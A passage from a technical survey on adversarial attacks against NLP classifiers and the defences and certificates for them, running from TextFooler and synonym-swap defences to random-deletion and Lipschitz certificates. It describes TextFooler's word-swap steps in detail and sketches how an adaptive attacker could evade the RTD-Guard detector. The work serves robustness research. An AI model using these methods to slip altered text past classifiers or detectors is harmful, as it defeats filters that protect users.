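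Even after certification, a deployed classifier has to take a vote on every text it receives, because the guarantee applies to the majority vote. RanMASK used 1,000 copies of each text for predictions in its certification tests and 100 in its attack tests, whereas a network trained with interval bounds needs only one run. A close vote can also come out wrong if the sample is small. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote towards a tie, so a program designed to abstain from close votes often gives no answer.

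## 2019–2026: empirical defences for pretrained classifiers

Randomised smoothing can certify BERT, but every prediction then takes many runs of the network. Most empirical defences need less computation. From 2019, researchers often tested them with TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019).

### TextFooler

TextFooler is a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's probabilities. It works as follows:

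1. Delete each word in turn, record how far the correct category's probability falls, and rank the words by this fall. Skip common words such as "the".
2. For the highest-ranked word, list up to 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
3. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech. Also discard any that change the sentence too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector.
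4. If any remaining neighbour changes the classifier's answer, insert the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, insert the one that most lowers the correct category's probability and move on to the next word.

The table gives its effect on BERT, using 1,000 test texts from each dataset:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Words changed |
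|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

Most of the attack's damage depends on how it ranks the words to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 80.8% of AG News items correctly. Retraining BERT with successful attacks added to the training data raised its accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 18.7% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

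### Training inside the synonym region

Some defences cover all of a word's synonyms with fewer extra points than an interval box. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* describe training inside the convex hull of the synonyms, the smallest convex region that contains all their vectors. Every point in it is a weighted average:

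v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T = 1

Here v₁ to v_T are the vectors of the original word and its permitted substitutes. In the earlier two-word example, with vectors (1.0, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.1), the region is the straight line between them. The classifier's score, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, falls from 0.6 to 0.1 along this line, staying positive. The point (0.6, 0.4), which prevented the interval proof, lies outside the region. But a deep network isn't linear, so a search of the region can miss harmful points, and neither defence provides a proof.

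*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* introduces ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), a defence that searches for the weighted blend of word vectors that raises the loss most. It computes the weights by applying softmax to unrestricted numbers, so gradient steps on those numbers can't move the blend outside the convex hull of the word vectors. An attacker can't type a blend of several words, so the search also penalises the entropy of the weights, −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ, which is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when all the words have equal weight. The penalty raised the accuracy of a convolutional network on IMDB from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, an attack that replaces the most influential words first.

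Because each blend depends on all the synonyms' vectors, training moves those vectors together. Much of the robustness ends up in the vectors. An LSTM with ordinary training and fixed ASCC vectors had 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% with standard vectors. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.1% instead of 88.5%.

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble blends the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, drawing the initial weights from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's concentration parameter determines whether one word usually gets nearly all the weight or the words get similar shares. Gradient steps then change the weights to raise the loss, and the network trains on the blend from every step.

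This defence also blends words when it classifies a text. If an attacker has replaced "found" with "discovered", it blends the synonyms of "discovered", some of which may not be synonyms of "found". Training therefore also covers synonyms of synonyms, with lower weights. For each prediction, the classifier averages its outputs over 16 random blends, giving more weight to confident ones.

On IMDB, an LSTM with this defence had 88.2% clean accuracy and 77.2% accuracy under the genetic attack, run without the attack's language-model filter. Ordinary training gave 89.8% and 0.0%, and certified interval training gave 76.8% and 64.3%. In a separate ablation, accuracy under this attack fell from 75.4% to 30.4% without the synonyms of synonyms and to 40.8% without the gradient steps. With a single blend per prediction, accuracy was 66.0%, so the random averaging explains only a small part of the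 robustness.

### Giving synonyms one code

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, replaced each word with a code shared by its synonyms before the text reached the classifier. Their program assigns codes in order from the most to the least frequent word in the vocabulary. For each word without a code, it finds the ten nearest neighbours within a set distance in counter-fitted vectors. If any of these neighbours has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one that does. Otherwise, the word itself becomes a new code. The program then gives the word's code to any neighbours that still lack one.

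Each word keeps its first code, which prevents some of the chains that grouped "good" with "bad" when Jia and colleagues merged all connected synonyms. But two synonyms can then end up with different codes, so an attacker can still change the classifier's input by swapping them. Starting with frequent words helped, while processing the words in random order made the defence much weaker.

With this encoding, BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.3% to 89.5%, and its accuracy was 89.3% under each of three attacks. The attacks search for synonym swaps in different ways, so their identical scores suggest that the encoding had removed nearly all the swaps available to them. The attacks took their synonyms from the same counter-fitted vectors as the defence, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker with a different list. Wang and colleagues attacked only 200 texts per dataset,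 chosen from those the model had classified correctly.

### A cheaper attack for training

Attacks such as TextFooler are slow because they run the classifier once for every deleted word. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a faster attack called A2T, short for "attacking to training". It ranks all the words with a single gradient calculation:

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₑᵢ L‖₁

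A2T scores each word's importance by summing the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries for that word's vector. It also checks sentence similarity with a smaller network. A2T attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5,988 seconds, while TextFooler took 17,268 seconds.

Before each of three passes through the training data, the program generates new adversarial texts, numbering about 20% of the training set. The classifier then trains on these and the original texts. BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB rose from 93.97% to 94.49%, and TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0%. If that rate was calculated only over reviews that BERT classified correctly before the attack, as is usual, accuracy under attack rose from about 14% to 32%.

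The retrained BERT correctly classified 93.96% of the TextFooler reviews that had fooled ordinary BERT, but new attacks aimed at the retrained model still succeeded two times in three. Testing only on the old attacks would have made the defence look much stronger. The benefit also varied by dataset. TextFooler's success rate fell by only one percentage point on Rotten Tomatoes, from 91.6% to 90.6%, and rose by two points on Yelp.

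Yoo and Qi also tried taking replacement words from BERT's predictions for a hidden word. These fit the sentence but may change its meaning. On IMDB, training on them reduced clean accuracy to 93.05% and left BERT slightly more vulnerable to TextFooler than ordinary training did.

These are the results for BERT from the four original papers:

| Defence | Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
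|---|---|---|---|
| ASCC | IMDB, genetic | 92.2%, 77.5% | 16.4%, 70.2% |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | SNLI, genetic | 90.5%, 89.3% | 19.9%, 61.6% |
| Synonym encoding | IMDB, genetic | 92.3%, 89.5% | 40.7%, 89.3% |
| A2T | IMDB, TextFooler | 94.0%, 94.5% | about 14%, about 32% |

The table can't show which defence is best, because even undefended BERT scored 16.4% in one paper and 40.7% in another, on the same dataset and under an attack of the same name.

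### A common test

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven published defences and defence variants under one set of rules. They ran the attacks with a toolkit from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, which contains 16 published attacks. The rules were:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder.
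- Each word has at most 50 possible substitutes.
- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item and 10% in an IMDB review, or about 13 and 21 words in a text of average length.
- The attacker may query the classifier at most 50 times per word of text.

The defender could not use the attacker's synonym list. The attacker drew synonyms from counter-fitted word vectors and the defender from ordinary ones, so the two lists only partly overlapped. When a defence used several copies of a text, Li and colleagues averaged the copies' raw scores, because a majority vote can hide an attacker's progress.

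The table shows accuracy under TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacements. All the defences used BERT.

| Defence | AG News, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added to training | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD on word vectors | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
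| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own version of FreeLB, came first on both datasets under TextFooler and under TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word swaps. Under BERT-Attack, RanMASK did best on AG News, where ordinary FreeLB also scored higher than FreeLB++. On IMDB, FreeLB++ led SAFER under that attack by only 1.4 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 reviews. Li and colleagues chose the number of training steps for FreeLB++ separately for each dataset, but used settings from the original papers for the other defences.

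### Removing FreeLB's size limit

FreeLB++ drops FreeLB's rule of shortening any shift in the word vectors that is longer than ε. Each of its t steps has length α, so the total shift is at most

‖δ‖ ≤ tα

and the number of steps now determines how far the search can go. Li and colleagues measured the effect of different limits on BERT's accuracy:

| Limit on the shift | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler |
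|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 94.9 | 21.8 |
| ε = 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 |
| None | 94.9 | 45.8 | 95.2 | 45.2 |

The usual limit of 0.01 on the size of the shift kept training too close to the original vectors, probably well short of most real substitutes. Without a limit, PGD did almost as well as FreeLB, so the size of the shift seems to matter more than how FreeLB accumulates gradients. Larger shifts help only up to a point. FreeLB++ was most robust with 30 steps and became less accurate with more, which Li and colleagues attribute to training on vectors that no longer resemble the original text.

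With wider shifts, FreeLB's accuracy against BERT-Attack fell from 43.6% to 42.5%. Even against TextFooler, the best defence lost almost half its accuracy on AG News.

### Defending without the attacker's synonym list

Several defences owed much of their earlier success to using the same synonyms as the attacker. Li and colleagues ran three of them both ways and measured accuracy under TextFooler:

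| Defence | With the attacker's list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

Without the list, these defences lost between 10.8 and 16.2 points. Clean accuracy rose in each case, by at most 0.9 points. Li and colleagues recommend withholding the list in future tests, since a developer can't choose an attacker's synonyms. They did not test synonym encoding, which may depend even more on a shared list because it removes only the swaps on its list.

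### Whether the attacks preserve meaning

A synonym attack should count as successful only if the correct label stays the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) found that many reported successes failed this test. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". BERT then classified the review as negative, which is a reasonable label for the new text.

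People rated whether changes made by TextFooler and the genetic attack preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 as the minimum acceptable average. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. People shown a mixture of real and altered film-review sentences correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

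Jin and colleagues' own raters had been more favourable. They gave TextFooler's film-review sentences a similarity of 0.91 out of 1, and their labels for original and altered sentences agreed 92% of the time. Label agreement was only 85% on SNLI, where Jin and colleagues acknowledge that replacing "kid" with "girl" can turn an entailment into a neutral pair. Part of the difference in ratings may come from asking about similarity, since Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

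Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The average meaning ratings rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on Rotten Tomatoes, but the attack rarely succeeded:

| Dataset | Original rules, attack success | Stricter rules, attack success |
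|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it alone raised the attack's success rate on IMDB to 87.1%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 15.0%.

A better search restored little of the success rate lost under the stricter rules. With those rules, the genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of Rotten Tomatoes texts and TextFooler's search on 10.6%, although the genetic search used about 160 times as many queries. The genetic search also did slightly better under TextFooler's original rules, so TextFooler had reported more successes than the genetic attack because its rules were looser, not because its search was better.

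### What doubtful attacks do to defence scores

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every altered text belongs to the perturbation set. If that set contains only meaning-preserving edits, counting texts whose meaning has changed as failures can lower the score below the model's true robust accuracy.

This makes undefended models look worse and defences look more useful. An undefended BERT with a clean accuracy of about 92% would keep about 79% accuracy on IMDB under the stricter attack, which has a success rate of 13.9%. BERT with ASCC had a clean accuracy of 77.5% in its original paper, so it could not have reached 79% even if every attack failed. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained separately for different papers, but it shows that a defence can lose more correct answers by lowering clean accuracy than it saves by blocking attacks.

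A defence can also gain credit for ignoring real changes in meaning. If "riveting" becomes "baffling" in a review and the classifier still labels it positive, this counts as robustness in the evaluation, although it is closer to the overstability that Jia and Liang found in reading comprehension models.

The common test of Li and colleagues reduces this problem but does not remove it, because its minimum sentence similarity of 0.84 is well below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues needed for acceptable ratings. Some of the failures in its table therefore probably come from attacks that changed the meaning of the text, so small differences between defences deserve little weight.

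The stricter rules have their own bias, since a high similarity threshold also excludes valid synonyms. Some attackers don't need good grammar, as long as readers understand the message. Models also still make real errors under these rules. In a review advising readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, changing "film" to "films" made BERT classify the review as positive.

### Detecting altered text

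Odd word choices that weaken an attack's claim to preserve meaning also make it easier to detect. A detector can flag a suspicious text for rejection or human review, which leaves the classifier unchanged. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, built one from ELECTRA, a pretrained model that learned to spot replaced words. During ELECTRA's original training, one network replaced some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, learned to tell which words were replacements. RTD-Guard uses this discriminator without further training:

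1. Compute the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. Hide the five most suspicious tokens.
3. Run the classifier on the original text x and on the version with hidden tokens, xᵐ.
4. Take the category c that the classifier chose for x and calculate S = ( f(x)_c − f(xᵐ)_c )², where f(·)_c is the probability of that category.
5. Flag the text if S is above 0.09, which means that the probability has changed by more than 0.3.

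In one AG News item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier switched from Sci/Tech, at 97% confidence, to World, at 54%. When RTD-Guard hid the suspicious tokens, the classifier returned to Sci/Tech at 96%. The probability of World had fallen from 54% to at most 4%, giving a score of at least 0.25, and RTD-Guard flagged the text. Hiding a few odd words in an unaltered text usually changes the classifier's confidence much less.

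Zhu and colleagues tested four word-substitution attacks on BERT, including the stricter version of TextFooler. The table shows the share of altered texts detected when the detector also flags 10% of genuine ones:

| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Stricter TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| IMDB | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Yelp | 99.1% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 100% |

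The attacks BAE and BERT-Attack both take replacement words from a language model. RTD-Guard outperformed six other detectors in 11 of 12 tests. It processed 2,444 news items in 35.3 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone and 384.1 seconds for a detector that deletes each word in turn.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a serious burden where attacks are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 texts were altered, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag 99 genuine texts, so only about one alert in eleven would be correct. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

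Zhu and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. In their threat model, the attacker queries only the classifier, and all the altered texts came from attacks on an undefended BERT. The good results against the stricter version of TextFooler suggest that closer synonyms and correct grammar are not enough to avoid detection, but that attack was not designed to evade detection.

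An adaptive attacker could download the same ELECTRA discriminator and reject any substitute that the discriminator flags. The attacker could also change more words than the detector masks, so that the classifier still gives the wrong answer after masking. Either requirement would make the search harder, but these tests don't measure how much harder.

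## 2021–2026: certificates for more kinds of edit

Most of the certificates described so far cover only substitutions, so they don't hold if an attacker adds a single word. From 2021, researchers worked on proofs that also cover insertions, deletions and changes to single characters.

### Edit distance

SAFER and RanMASK compare two texts position by position. The number of positions where the texts differ is their Hamming distance, which is defined only for texts of equal length. A substitution certificate therefore doesn't cover even a one-word insertion, such as changing "the plot was thin" to "the whole plot was thin".

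Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, allows for insertions and deletions as well. A program can compute the distance d(x, y) between two texts by working through both from the left:

- If one text is empty, d is the number of words left in the other.
- If both start with the same word, drop it from both at no cost.
- Otherwise, try dropping the first word of x, of y, or of both. Take the smallest distance that results and add 1.

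In the example, "the" drops out of both texts, removing "whole" costs 1, and the rest matches, so the distance is 1.

Edits can be counted in words, characters or bytes. Splitting "miserable" into "mis erable" is one character edit but two word edits, because it replaces one word and adds another. This kind of change defeated the encodings of Jones and colleagues.

Interval bound propagation doesn't extend easily to edit distance, because its boxes need a fixed number of positions. It has trouble even with substitutions if the attacker may use any character. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out that the box at every position must then contain every character's vector. The region therefore includes all texts of that length, even if the attacker may change only one character.

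### ARC: edits written as rules

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) introduced Abstract Recursive Certification (ARC), which kept interval bounds but had the developer write the permitted edits as rules. Each rule matches a short run of words, lists the possible replacements and limits how often the attacker may use it.

In their example, one rule deletes "to" or "the", and another changes "movie" to "film" or "movies". If the attacker may use each rule once, "to the movie" has nine versions, including the original. Longer texts and more rules soon give too many versions to check one by one.

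Because an LSTM reads from left to right, "to the movie" and "to the film" put it in the same state after two words, so ARC computes that state once and reuses it. ARC also merges states that differ. For each position in the text and each number of edits used so far, it keeps one interval per unit that contains every value the unit could have. To process the next word, ARC computes the results of leaving it unchanged and of applying each rule that could change it, then keeps the smallest interval for each unit that contains all the results.

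The computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, but merging makes the bounds looser. If one set of texts puts a unit between 1 and 2 and another puts it between 10 and 12, the merged interval runs from 1 to 12, although no text gives a value between 2 and 10. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that ARC works well for up to two substitutions and much less well beyond that. A rule that let the attacker insert any word would also need an interval spanning the whole vocabulary. ARC therefore suits short lists of specific edits, and it works only for LSTMs and their variants.

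### Random deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of randomised smoothing to certify robustness to arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions. The method makes many copies of an input, deletes each element of each copy with probability p, closes the gaps and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on the copies. Huang and colleagues train the classifier on inputs shortened in the same way.

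The proof that deleting words protects against insertions only requires that two neighbouring texts often produce the same fragment. For example, "the plot was thin" and "the whole plot was thin" can both shrink to "plot thin", and the classifier must give that fragment the same answer whichever text it came from.

The bound for substitutions takes a few lines to derive. Suppose the attacker replaces r words, and the same positions are then deleted from the original and altered texts. Let μ be the share of correct votes on the original text.

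1. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all r changed positions. The two fragments are then identical and get the same vote.
2. In the remaining share of cases, 1 − pʳ, at least one changed word survives. At worst, the classifier was right on every one of these fragments of the original and is wrong on every one from the altered text.
3. The correct vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, so

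new share ≥ μ − 1 + pʳ

With a deletion rate of 0.9 and a vote share of 0.95 for one of two classes, that class keeps a share of at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.54 after five substitutions, so the prediction cannot change. After six, the lower bound is 0.95 − 1 + 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.48, which no longer guarantees a majority, so the certified radius is 5.

If the attacker only inserts r words, the deletions remove all of them with probability pʳ and leave an ordinary fragment of the original, so the new share is at least μpʳ. If the attacker only deletes r words, the altered text's fragments match those fragments of the original that had lost the same words. These make up a share pʳ of the original's fragments. Even if all the wrong votes fell among them, the wrong share would be at most (1 − μ)/pʳ. With the same rate and vote as before, the limits are:

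| Edits | Lower bound on the new share | Largest number certified |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions only | μ − 1 + pʳ | 5 |
| Insertions only | μpʳ | 6 |
| Deletions only | 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ | 21 |
| Any mixture | μ − 1 + pʳ | 5 |

Substitutions are the worst case, so their bound also covers every mixture of r edits.

Even a unanimous vote can certify r edits only if pʳ is above 0.5, where p is the deletion rate. This limits the radius to 6 edits at a deletion rate of 90% and 68 at 99%. A larger radius requires a higher deletion rate, which leaves less of the input for the classifier.

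Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the input is a program file and each element is a byte. The table shows their results on one of two collections, next to the largest radius that a unanimous vote would allow:

| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
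| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The medians are almost as high as the formula allows, so the votes must have been close to unanimous on at least half the files. A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file, but it isn't trivial, because 83% of the rule matches in a widely used rule-based scanner depended on fewer than 128 bytes. On the second collection, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered clean accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

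Malware authors want malicious files to pass as harmless and have little reason to make harmless files look malicious. The team shifted the voting threshold in favour of "malicious", which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy.

### Certified radii in words

In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues applied random deletion to text and extended the proof to more than two categories. The winner's share may fall by 1 − pʳ while the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the lead must be greater than 2(1 − pʳ). They used RoBERTa with 4,000 copies per certificate and 95% confidence, and compared the method with RanMASK. Of the three deletion rates tried, these are the results for the best one on each dataset:

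| Dataset | Average words | Words deleted | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius, CERT-ED | Median radius, RanMASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 7 |

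IMDB reviews are about as long as the spam messages, but their median radius is a third as large and clean accuracy drops far more on them. As the RanMASK results showed, sentiment can depend on a single word, so a large radius isn't always desirable. *RS-Del* gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one substitution away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". Any certificate of radius 1 for this sentence means that the classifier gives all three the same label.

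CERT-ED and RanMASK certify nearly the same radii, but RanMASK covers only substitutions. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the number of texts inside each certified region, which they call certified cardinality. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 38-word text has about 1.9 million versions with one substitution, and about two million more with one insertion or deletion. On satirical news, the median count was at least 10^54 for CERT-ED and about 10^47 for RanMASK. Much of that difference comes from CERT-ED's radius being one word larger.

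CERT-ED was also about three times as fast as RanMASK, because deletion shortens the input while masking leaves its length unchanged. It was more accurate in 38 of 50 tests with actual attacks. Its advantage was less consistent against attacks that insert or delete words, even though only its certificate covers those edits. The tests included attacks beyond the certified radius, where neither method guarantees anything.

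### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed deletion rate treats all texts alike. At 90%, a 1,000-word article keeps about 100 words, while a 30-word message keeps three. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore set the rate by the text's length n:

rate = max( p_min, 1 − k/n )

Here k is the number of words that a long text should keep on average, and p_min is the lowest deletion rate allowed. They chose k so that a text of average length gets the lowest rate. If the average is 230 words and p_min is 0.9, then k is 23. Longer texts also keep about 23 words, so a 460-word text gets a rate of 0.95 and a 1,150-word text gets 0.98. For substitutions, which leave the length unchanged, the largest possible radius rises from 6 at a rate of 0.9 to 13 at 0.95 and 34 at 0.98. Texts shorter than average stay at 0.9, since a lower rate might leave them with a radius of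 zero.

Variable deletion rates complicate the proof because adding a word can raise the rate, so the original and edited texts may produce the same fragment with different probabilities. The program assumes the least favourable distribution of correct votes among the shared fragments. It checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r edits, and increases r until one combination fails. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to find the best number of words to keep in each group.

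Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues report that their median certified region contains up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than those of earlier methods. In a 230-word text with a vocabulary of 50,000, each further edit multiplies the number of covered texts by about a million or more, so increasing the radius from 6 to 11 words would be enough to produce this gain. The mean radius, which is easier to interpret, rose by over 50% on average across four datasets. Clean accuracy was at most two points lower than with CERT-ED or RanMASK. The largest gains came on spam and unreliable news, where text lengths vary widely.

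### Character edits in a single run

All the deletion methods need thousands of runs of the network for each certificate, and the certificate holds only with a stated probability. Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified character edits with certainty in one run, using a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how much a single edit can change the output.

Let g be the correct category's lead in score over another category, and let G be the most that one character edit can change this lead. Then r edits can't reverse the order as long as rG is less than g. The certified radius is the smallest value of g/G across all the other categories, rounded down. With a lead of 2.5 and G = 1, the radius is 2.

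To find G, they multiply one limit per layer. This requires a distance between sequences of vectors, since the inner layers no longer contain characters. They use a version of edit distance in which replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector costs its length. For a network of convolutional layers, the result is

G = ‖w_y − w_z‖ · M(K₁) · … · M(K_l) · M(E)

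M(E) is the largest distance between any two character vectors, or the length of the longest one if that is greater. It bounds how much one edit can change the input. M(K) is the sum of the sizes of a layer's filter weights over all the positions the filter spans, because one changed character affects several neighbouring outputs. The first factor measures how much the last layer's weights for categories y and z differ.

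With ordinary training, G was between 129 and 2,850 on SST-2 and the method certified nothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its own limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. They used networks with one convolutional layer. For a single edit, they could also try every altered text and so measure robust accuracy exactly. The table gives the models with the best certified accuracy at one edit:

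| Dataset | Clean | One edit: exact | One edit: certified | Two edits: under attack | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |

The two-edit attack is Charmer, which some of the same researchers developed. On Fake-News, the certificate is nearly exact, though the test used only 50 articles. On AG News, the network is robust on 62.1% of items but the proof covers only 38.8%, and looseness in the bound accounts for the 23-point gap.

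Accuracy on unaltered text falls even more. On held-out SST-2 sentences, the same design scored between 86% and 89% with ordinary training and between 63% and 67% with the limit. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 55.7%.

The method's strength is its speed. Certifying an AG News item took about 0.01 seconds, whereas trying every single-character edit took 29 seconds. There can be more than 85,000 such edits. Interval bounds took 32 seconds and certified only 29.1% of the items.

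Lipschitz-based certificates for character edits do not yet cover transformers. Attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and most transformers take tokens as input instead of characters. A single typo can change how a word splits into tokens, and nobody has worked out a limit on the effect of that change.

### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud also limit how fast a network's output can change, but they use a separate limit for each pair of input and output numbers. Their growth bound matrix M has an entry Mᵢⱼ that is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input j, in either direction and for every possible input. If a word swap shifts the inputs by δ, then

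|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

The two-word example used for interval bounds shows how this works. The score was 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, and the swap lowered x₁ by 0.4 and x₂ by 0.3. The matrix entries have absolute values 2 and 1, so the score can change by at most 2(0.4) + 1(0.3) = 1.1. It started at 0.6, so the lower bound is −0.5, compared with −0.2 from the interval method and a true score of 0.1. The growth bound is looser because it leaves out the direction of each shift.

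Training adds the sum of M's entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards small slopes. Bouri and Saoud derived the matrix for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, a network that updates a memory linearly as it moves through the text. Training a bidirectional LSTM this way took 25 seconds per pass through the IMDB training data, compared with almost five minutes for interval training.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a limit on curvature, which is how quickly the slopes themselves change. Each entry Tᵢⱼₖ of their smooth growth bound tensor is at least as large as the corresponding second derivative, and their bound has a linear and a quadratic term:

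|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

The S-GBT paper presents the bound with the added quadratic term as a tighter guarantee. But the linear term is already a valid bound, because M limits the slope everywhere, so adding a term that is never negative can only loosen it. The quadratic term would help if the linear term used the actual slope at x. For example, the steepest slope of tanh(x) anywhere is 1, so for a shift of 0.5 from x = 2 the linear bound is 0.5, and the quadratic term raises it to about 0.60. With the actual slope at x = 2, which is only 0.07, the two terms together give 0.13. The true change is at most 0.06. Any benefit of S-GBT must therefore come from its effect on training, where penalising curvature may produce a network that is harder to fool.

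Bouri, Erradi and Saoud's main result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics. They measured this figure for a CNN under an attack called PSO, which searches for harmful combinations of word swaps, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy and not a proven guarantee. The 84.3% "certified" accuracy that Bouri and Saoud give for IMDB also comes from this attack. Neither paper reports the share of texts for which its bound proves the answer safe.

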